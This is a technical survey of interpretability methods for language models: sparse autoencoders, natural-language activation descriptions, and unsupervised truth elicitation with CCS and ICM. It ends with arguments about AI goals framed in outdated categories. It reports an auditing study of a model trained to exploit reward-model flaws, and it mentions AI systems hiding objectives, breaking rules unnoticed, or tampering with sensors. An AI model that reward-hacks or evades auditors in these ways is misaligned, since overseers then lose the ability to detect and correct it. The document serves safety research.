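A sparse autoencoder can combine features even when they often occur separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination, so it needs only "blue square". The larger dictionary is sparser, but it doesn't show that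 blue squares and blue circles have something in common.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a broad feature in one dictionary becomes several narrower ones in another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word, because everyone agrees on which letter a word starts with. In one SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they found two features for words beginning with L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. They don't consider this much of a problem, because both features are easy to find and whether one or two is better depends on what someone wants to know.

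Absorption is more troublesome because it is easy to miss. Another SAE for the same model had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own feature.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Every time the model reads "short", it represents both "short" and "starts with S". If these are two separate directions of equal strength, using a feature for each gives a penalty of λ × 2, as with the tax files. Merging "starts with S" into the feature for "short" reduces the penalty to λ × 1.41 and rebuilds the activations equally well. The general S feature still activates on all the other words that start with S, so it looks right to anyone who examines only the texts that activate it.

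Chanin and colleagues checked that the feature for "short" carried the information about spelling. Switching it off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

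Missed cases matter most when someone uses a feature as an alarm. A feature that seems to mean "deception" might not activate on one kind of deception that has its own feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features miss cases they should catch in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature, and checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that scored well for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. People who compared the texts without knowing their source judged most of the missed texts indistinguishable from real examples.

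So only about 6% of these features were unreliable. But Tian and colleagues had left out rare features and those that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which together made up nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

If an SAE found the features that a network uses, training it again should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired features across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, where 1 means the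 same direction and 0 means unrelated.

Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries trained with different random seeds. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were meaningful, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single run therefore misses features that a person would recognise.

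How much the dictionaries agree depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Dictionaries trained with the λ penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries did, and earlier studies of small λ-penalty dictionaries had found that they shared more than 90% of their features. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a universal list of the network's features.

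Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether researchers can identify the stable features without training several SAEs. They trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 features on a very small model, using three seeds for each setting, and called a feature stable if it had a close match in both of the other runs. About 64% were stable when each activation could use 64 features, 56% when it could use 128, and 3% when it could use 256. At 256, nearly four-fifths of the features were almost never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

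Six simple measurements from a single run predicted which features were stable, with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Activation frequency alone scored only 0.61. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that every run needs. The predictor worked almost as well on larger models from the same family.

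A stable feature can still be wrong, though a stability test that takes little compute is useful. Absorption appears in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined, so several runs could agree on an "S" feature that fails to activate on the word "short". Nelson and colleagues distinguish these two properties as statistical identifiability, where runs agree with each other, and structural identifiability, where the learned features match the true ones.

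### No right size

A single run may miss features only because its dictionary is too small. Leask and colleagues tested whether some dictionary size would give canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2.

One test for completeness is to move features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature has supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, some information is now counted twice. Features with no similar direction in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

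Researchers tested whether features in a large dictionary break down further by training a second SAE on the features' directions. It described each of 49,152 features as a combination of about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with a small dictionary.

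The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. But their results give little reason to expect that increasing the dictionary's size will eventually produce the right features. Small dictionaries omit some features, and large ones combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task, so what counts as a feature depends on the researcher's purpose.

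### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it rebuilds activations and how well people or language models can describe its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied these measures to SAEs trained on the activations of networks that had learned nothing. To make these networks, they took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers of similar magnitude.

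In many settings, particularly with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well for interpretability as features from the trained ones. This is probably because language is already sparse. Each word appears in few sentences, and a random network can preserve this pattern without computing anything useful. As a check, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

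The features themselves did differ. In the random networks they stayed specific to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. So SAEs may well find things a network has learned, but a high interpretability score is not evidence that they have.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. In one version, each feature began with a random direction and training could move it only slightly, to a cosine similarity of no less than 0.8 with where it started. In others, the directions, or the patterns that activated each feature, stayed completely random. The restricted dictionaries came close to ordinary ones on every standard measure:

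| Measure | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with some unrelated direction that the SAE needs, so these features could learn a good deal. Still, the comparison shows that an SAE can do well on the standard measures without learning its directions freely, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them.

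### Comparisons with linear probes

A more practical test is whether SAEs help with useful tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 data sets for detecting a concept in text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on a model's activations and another on the features an SAE extracted from those activations. They expected the SAE to help most in difficult conditions, with few examples, wrong labels or classes of very unequal size. On average, the SAE classifier did worse than the one trained on activations in every condition. Their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* adds that some early gains disappeared once they compared the SAE with stronger alternatives.

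Similarly, Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE feature matched a linear probe at detecting the first letters of words. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests when the requests differed from those in training. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

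These results are less surprising given that the SAE's features are an imperfect summary of the activations, so a classifier that uses them has less information than one that uses the activations directly. A probe also uses labels to find the direction that matters for basketball, whereas the SAE learned its directions without those labels.

### Controlling false discoveries

Searching a large dictionary for features related to some topic can produce many false matches. If a researcher tests 32,768 features for a connection with sentiment, and each has a 5% chance of passing by accident, more than 1,600 will pass on average even if none has any connection.

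Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapted a method from statistics called knockoffs. For each feature, a program generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. A classifier then trains on the real features and the copies together. The score for feature j is

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|,

where β_j is the weight that the classifier gives to the feature and β̃_j is the weight it gives to the copy. A useless feature should lose to its copy as often as it wins. The number of copies that win by a wide margin therefore estimates how many useless features also won by that margin.

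Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features in a small model, using 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews, and aimed for at most 10% false discoveries on average. The method accepted the 129 features that beat their copies by at least 0.158. Meeting the target required that no more than 11 copies beat their originals by that margin.

The guarantee depends on a good model of how the features vary. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for features that are usually zero. He also overstates his result when he describes the 75% of features that failed as noise or spurious correlations, because a feature for legal citations would fail a test about film reviews and still be a genuine feature of the model. The method can control how many irrelevant features a researcher accepts, but only after someone has supplied labels that define relevance.

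### Discovering concepts nobody specified

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defends SAEs, arguing that they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. In most of the studies with negative results, researchers wanted to detect a concept they already knew or make a model express it, which a probe or a well-written instruction can do directly. But suppose a newspaper editor wants to know what makes readers click on headlines. An editor who has not thought of surprise would not know to train a linear probe for it, whereas an SAE provides a list of candidate concepts that the editor can compare with the number of clicks.

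One project used sparse autoencoders to suggest concepts that predict clicks on headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress. Another used a related method to examine what a language model represents while it works. When the model wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before it began the line that would end with the rhyme.

This defence fits the evidence well. A researcher looking for ideas does not need a complete or unique dictionary, because a later experiment can test each idea, and a bad one wastes only a little time. Splitting and absorption are a bigger problem for someone who wants to show that a model has no feature for deception, since the feature may just be missing from that dictionary. The examples also show that relevance comes from outside the SAE, which listed the concepts in the headlines while the click data determined which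 ones mattered.

Safety researchers face this situation when they suspect that a model has a bad aim but do not know what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created such a case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents that described supposed flaws in reward models, which are programs that grade a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

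Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its internals and its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The contest shows that SAEs can contribute to an audit, but not how much they add to the other methods. The task may also have been easier than a real audit, because the training documents described the relevant concepts in plain English. An objective that developed without such descriptions might be harder to recognise in a list of features.

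### Tools that describe activations in words

By late 2026 researchers had developed several tools that turn activations directly into text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares three of them. The oldest, the logit lens, needs no training. It treats the activations at an intermediate layer as if they came from the last one and reads off the words the model would predict next. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer specific questions about activations, such as whether the speaker is lying, but someone has to think of the question first.

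*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder, in which one copy of the model writes a short English description of an activation h and another tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding h accurately. The method requires neither a question nor a dictionary. The description takes the place of z in an SAE, so nobody has to work out afterwards what each feature means, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) extends the idea to differences between activations.

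Describing features in English helps with some problems of fixed dictionaries. A description can mention French and tax separately even if they always occur together, because the model has already learned a word for each. This preference for concepts with their own words comes from human-written text, and it may make the method worse at describing features people have no word for. Training also involves some human guidance, since the pair starts by imitating descriptions that another language model wrote.

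*From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions sometimes make false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make this less frequent. The objective may explain this, since it rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the activation and does not penalize false details that the second copy ignores or that help it do so.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether these tools can show an auditor what information a model has but has not stated, whether a misleading hint influenced it, and whether it has made something up without disclosing it. Giving the tool several layers and positions at once improved the results, and they also found ways to reduce false claims. Performance on every test improved early in training but sometimes got worse with longer training, so a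 description that captures more of an activation can evidently be less useful to an auditor.

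## Extracting what a language model knows without labels

An auditor often wants to find only the feature that tracks whether a language model represents a statement as true. A linear probe can look for this feature using statements labelled true or false. But people can't reliably label answers to questions they can't answer themselves, and a probe trained on their mistakes may learn to predict what people believe. Researchers have therefore tried to find the feature without labels. They can test their methods on questions with known answers, and so check directly whether an unsupervised search finds the intended feature or just the most prominent one.

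A model "knows" something, in the loose sense used here, if its weights hold information about the world that helps it predict successfully. Its output can still contradict that information. For example, a model trained to imitate people may repeat a common misconception because people do.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that truth obeys logic. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and they expected few other features in a language model to behave this way. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that does:

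1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺ and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. Together they form a contrast pair.
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
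4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations for a text x into a number p(x) between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that x is true.

The probe's training minimises the average over all pairs of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalises a pair whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. The first term is still needed, because a probe could satisfy the second by giving every text a probability of 0. If a probe gives the two texts about cats 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0.25 if it gives both 0.5, and 1 if it gives both 0.

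The method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the more accurate one, so they used the correct answers for this one choice. They also describe a way to make the choice without labels in principle.

On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This made little difference to most models, but the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model stayed above 80%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on that model's answers, so the unfamiliar format, rather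 than the false answers, may have caused the drop. The test therefore doesn't clearly show that CCS can recover the truth from a misled model.

Burns and colleagues also concluded that truth is a salient feature of these models, meaning that it is easy to find. CCS often worked with only a few contrast pairs, and sometimes with one. They also tried a simpler method, which took the difference between the two activations in each pair and split the pairs along the first principal component of those differences. This gave 70.1% accuracy, almost as good as CCS.

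That second result also raises a doubt about the method. Principal component analysis uses no logical conditions, so if it does nearly as well, the conditions in the loss may contribute little. Both methods would then depend on truth being the largest difference left within a pair after the researchers remove the effect of the last word.

### Why the loss does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the best possible CCS loss. Let h(q) be 1 or 0 for each question q, by any rule at all. It could be 1 when the question has an even number of letters. Now take the probe with

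p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The first term of the loss is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. The second is min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0. Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a lower loss. The probe's answer to the question is

½[h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q),

so it answers "yes" exactly when the number of letters is even.

The proof works because the loss only compares the two texts within a pair. It requires the probe to give opposite verdicts on "Yes" and "No", but it doesn't constrain which answer gets which verdict for any given question.

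A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes, using a version of the loss that is symmetric between confidence near 0 and near 1. For any probe and any other set of answers to the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers. It outputs 1 − p(x) instead of p(x) for both texts wherever the original probe's answer differs.

The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions. They don't show that a linear probe can compute these functions from a real model's activations, or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to the impossibility theorem for disentangled representations. In both cases the outcome depends on inductive bias, and experiments are needed to find out whether that bias favours truth.

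### Banana, Shed and Alice

The first experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The unsupervised methods did well with ordinary prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, and accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Principal component analysis and a standard clustering method now separated the prompts by their last word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values. A plot of the activations showed a large split between "Banana" and "Shed" and a smaller one between good and bad reviews, so the model still represented sentiment, but less prominently than the last word.

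Real data sets are unlikely to contain added words like "Banana", so the next experiment used something more natural. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then stated that Alice thought the review was positive, or that she thought it was negative, again at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than a feature for what Alice believes.

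In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer when a text was about a company, but it never included her opinion of the text in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies, while the other methods mostly stayed accurate. The probes were harder to mislead on a model further trained to follow instructions, where it took several repetitions of Alice's opinion about the film reviews.

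The distraction in these experiments was deliberate, but the methods were also sensitive to ordinary differences in wording. On questions that invite common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths made the methods more accurate on Chinchilla. Someone without the correct answers could not have told which wording worked better.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more logical conditions would rule out "Banana" but not Alice. A model that predicts internet text benefits from features for what many kinds of people believe, including political groups and famous individuals, and a person's beliefs also tend to be consistent. Collin Burns had suggested that only a few features would pass such tests, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short,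 but neither side has counted the candidates in a real model.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept that many features satisfy simple logical constraints and add a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of examples together and searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. For example, if the model is given the label "true" for "honesty is more harmless than lying", it should assign a high probability to "true" for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", because both fit one idea of harmlessness.

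The method measures this mutual predictability as

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples),

where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ and P(yᵢ | …) is the probability the language model gives it. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict. The method therefore subtracts I(D), the number of contradictions between labels, such as two different answers to one sum both marked correct. The full score is

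U(D) = α P(D) − I(D),

where α sets the balance between the two. Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the labels so far. The search can also return to examples it has already labelled.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
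4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it changes U by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), where T falls as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search escape from a poor start. With the settings Wen and colleagues used, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. Once the search ends, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

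They compared the results with training on correct labels. For the task of judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless, they used labels from people instead, with one person's judgement for each pair. The table gives the accuracy of each method as a percentage:

| Task | ICM | Training on supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
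| Telling truths from common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Judging chatbot replies | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Guessing an author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | not tested |

The last task is closest to the situation that motivates this work, because the model did better than people. Five hired annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and correctly identified the man's post about 60% of the time. ICM reached 80% without their labels.

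ICM's labels were also better for training than their accuracy would suggest. Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, and models did worse with these. The researchers suspect that ICM's mistakes follow the model's own understanding of the task, which makes the labels easier to learn from.

They then used a faster version of the method to train a chatbot from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 comparisons between outputs, and they used these labels to train a reward model, which scored the chatbot's outputs during training. They trained a second chatbot with a reward model trained on human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses for its products. Another production reward model then scored both chatbots. The two had about the same average score, but the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety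 and worse on maths and code.

The two reward models themselves were less evenly matched. With 5,000 examples each, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. It reached 66% accuracy on two difficult sets of comparisons, while most of the others were near chance.

### Poems about the sun

To show a limitation of ICM, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who loves poems about the sun. They built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", counted that one as better, and had the model judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. They explain that the preference was not salient to the model, which doesn't normally judge poems by whether they mention the sun.

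A language model can surely detect the word "sun", and in this data set only one poem in each pair contained it. But the model had no reason to connect the word with "better". If the prompt had asked which poem mentioned the sun, the task would probably have been easy.

In the experiments where ICM succeeded, the prompts named the concept that the researchers wanted. The text for chatbot replies included the claim that one response "is more helpful and harmless" than the other, and the model had to mark the claim true or false. People thus told ICM what to look for in words instead of labels, so it didn't have to find the intended feature among everything the model represents. The search still contributed something, since the pretrained models were often near chance when simply asked. But ICM works when the model understands the words the way people meant them. Wen and colleagues still want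 people to write the principles an assistant should follow and to check that the model interprets them as intended.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods can work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

where the model gives the probability of each answer after seeing the earlier ones. (ICM differs slightly, because it predicts each label from all the others.) If the model gives each of 100 answers a probability of 0.9, the coherence is about −15, which means that the answers take 15 bits to describe. At 0.6 each, they take 74 bits. Maximising coherence therefore amounts to preferring the answers with the shortest description, with the pretrained model as the description language.

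A familiar answer to the ugly duckling theorem is to prefer short descriptions, but someone has to choose the language for those descriptions. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from the prior that most closely matches the process that generated the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest match available in practice because it has learned from so much human text, and that it therefore already contains the supervision. This fits the poems well, since human writing contains plenty of evidence about which poems people admire and almost none about one imaginary reader's love of the sun.

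### Salience in weak-to-strong generalization

Wen and colleagues conclude that their method can elicit only what is salient to the model, but they give no way to test for salience beforehand. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), whose first author was again Collin Burns, had earlier tried to measure salience. It studied whether a weak supervisor can bring out abilities that a stronger model already has. The researchers fine-tuned a large language model on labels produced by a small one, mistakes included, and compared it with a large model trained on correct labels. If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the procedure has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%.

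On standard language tasks, the large models recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller, and the largest often recovered more than half. They usually recovered about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The large models may have succeeded where they did because they already represented the task, so the labels only needed to indicate which task it was. But a large model could also learn to copy its supervisor. The research group EleutherAI notes that a large model could in principle lower its loss further by modelling the supervisor's mistakes.

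*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* measured salience by how well a linear probe trained on correct labels could read the task from the model's last layer. The probe averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Fine-tuning the model on the weak labels before training the probe on correct ones raised the probe's accuracy to 78%, which shows that the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model.

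Training without task labels could also help. The researchers further trained the large model to predict the text of chatbot conversations, leaving out which replies people had preferred. The model then recovered roughly 10–20% more of the gap on the preference task. The researchers compare this to how training on product reviews produced a sentiment unit.

Linear readability is an imperfect measure of salience, however. When Farquhar and colleagues tested sorting texts by topic, a linear probe trained with labels could solve the task, but the unsupervised methods performed near chance. The measure also requires correct labels, which are missing in the cases where someone would want to know whether a concept is salient. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among its open questions.

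Awano and Suzuki (2026) gave a theoretical answer in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their mathematical model, an input is a list of d numbers, and each task depends on a single direction in that d-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the search for this direction to a space of s dimensions. They prove that a small network trained on a weak teacher's outputs can then find the direction with a number of examples that grows as s^(3/2), regardless of d. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without pretraining, a learner would need at least on the order of 10,000.

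On this account, a concept is easy to elicit when pretraining has left few directions to search. This is clearer than calling the concept "salient", but Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining narrows the search instead of explaining how, and they tested the theory only on artificial data. Their weak teacher also specialises in the target task, so the network still depends on it to identify which task to learn.

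### Stress tests with competing features

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how several methods perform when truth competes with other features. The methods included CCS, principal component analysis, several ways of prompting, and probes trained on labelled answers to a much easier task. Instead of ICM, they used a method that takes less compute and repeatedly shows the model its own earlier labels as examples. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, had found that this method and ICM produce labels of similar accuracy. The results from Canavan and colleagues are therefore only indirect evidence about ICM.

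In the first test, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers added a cue to one solution at random, so that it carried no information about which was correct:

| Cue | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution | more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | up to 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | up to 2 points |

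Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they infer this salience from the same drops in accuracy it is supposed to explain. An independent measure of salience would make the explanation much stronger.

The second test used public statements about politics, with no planted cue. Each statement was labelled for accuracy and for whether it was left-wing, and the two labels were unrelated. Every method's predictions matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked about leaning. This was still true when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, except for combinations of many probes from principal component analysis. In a similar test on comments from a news site, most methods' predictions matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the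 prompt asked about explicitness.

These results suggest that naming a concept in the prompt does not reliably lead the methods to find it. The prompt included the words "factually correct", but the methods mostly found something else. The tests used a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might respond better to the wording.

The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they combined up to 256 probes, hoping that at least some would track the truth. In the other, they added a little supervision by training a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, an easy task, along with the unlabeled difficult questions. Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither worked reliably. In 2024, Walter Laurito and colleagues tried sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's own average, which ought to remove a distraction such as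 the professor, but this made no appreciable difference.

### Lopsided data and silent failure

Unbalanced data is another problem, and it could cripple CCS. Most tests of these methods use equal numbers of true and false examples, but someone looking for malicious computer code will mostly have harmless code. Suppose that every claim in the training set is correct. Then every text that ends by calling its claim true is right, and every text that ends by calling its claim false is wrong. CCS subtracts the average of each group to remove the effect of the last word, but here that would also remove the difference between right and wrong texts. CCS and principal component analysis did get significantly worse on maths solutions when all of them were correct. Surprisingly, they did as well as usual or better when all of them were incorrect, although the same argument applies.

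The methods did worse on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained only on the comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

Some questions also have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with claims about what governments ought to do, and checked whether the methods gave more confident scores to the maths. If a method treated the two kinds of claim alike, maths would account for 50% of the spread in its scores. Maths accounted for less than 60% for every method that had no labels for these questions. The researchers concede that the mixture is unrealistic.

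In all of these tests the researchers had the correct answers, so they could see the methods fail. Canavan and colleagues warn that real uses would lack this check. For example, someone searching for cases in which an AI system breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice would have no labelled cases to compare with the results. They couldn't detect the failure from the training loss either, because a probe for political leaning can reach the same CCS loss as a probe for truth.

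## The safety argument about categories no human specified

A long-standing argument in AI safety extends the worry about probes that track the wrong feature to whole AI systems:

1. Capable systems form their own categories.
2. Some of these differ from human categories.
3. People state goals, rules and questions in human categories.
4. A system's category and the human one can agree on every case that people test and diverge later.
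5. Inspecting the system does not reliably reveal the mismatch.
6. So a system may pursue or report something other than what people meant.

The fourth premise restates Goodman's problem of "grue", since "green" and "grue" agree on every emerald examined so far. The conclusion is only that this may happen, and how likely it is depends on how real systems learn.

### Goals in outdated terms

An early version of the argument concerns goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose programmers define its goal in terms of a model of the world, or ontology, that they understand. If the agent later adopts a better model, the goal may no longer refer to anything in it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, programmers might give an agent with a classical model of physics the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature,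 which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not contain atoms as basic objects, it has to translate its goal before it can plan.

The programmers could define the goal as a thermometer reading instead, because the agent's sensors stay the same when its model changes. But they care about the room's temperature, and the agent might tamper with the thermometer.

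De Blanc instead looks for a map from the new model's states to the old model's. In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A program searched for the maps between the two models that let each best predict the other's behaviour. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third.

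If φᵢⱼ is the probability that new position j corresponds to old position i, the translated utility is

U_new(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U_old(i).

This gives the right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other position 0, as one would hope. But if the goal had been to stand in the second position, the new second position would score 1 and the middle one about 0.5. The two models don't determine whether the programmers would have wanted that. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

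*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI built to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The programmers might define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four others, but they may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or where to find it in the AI's model of the world.

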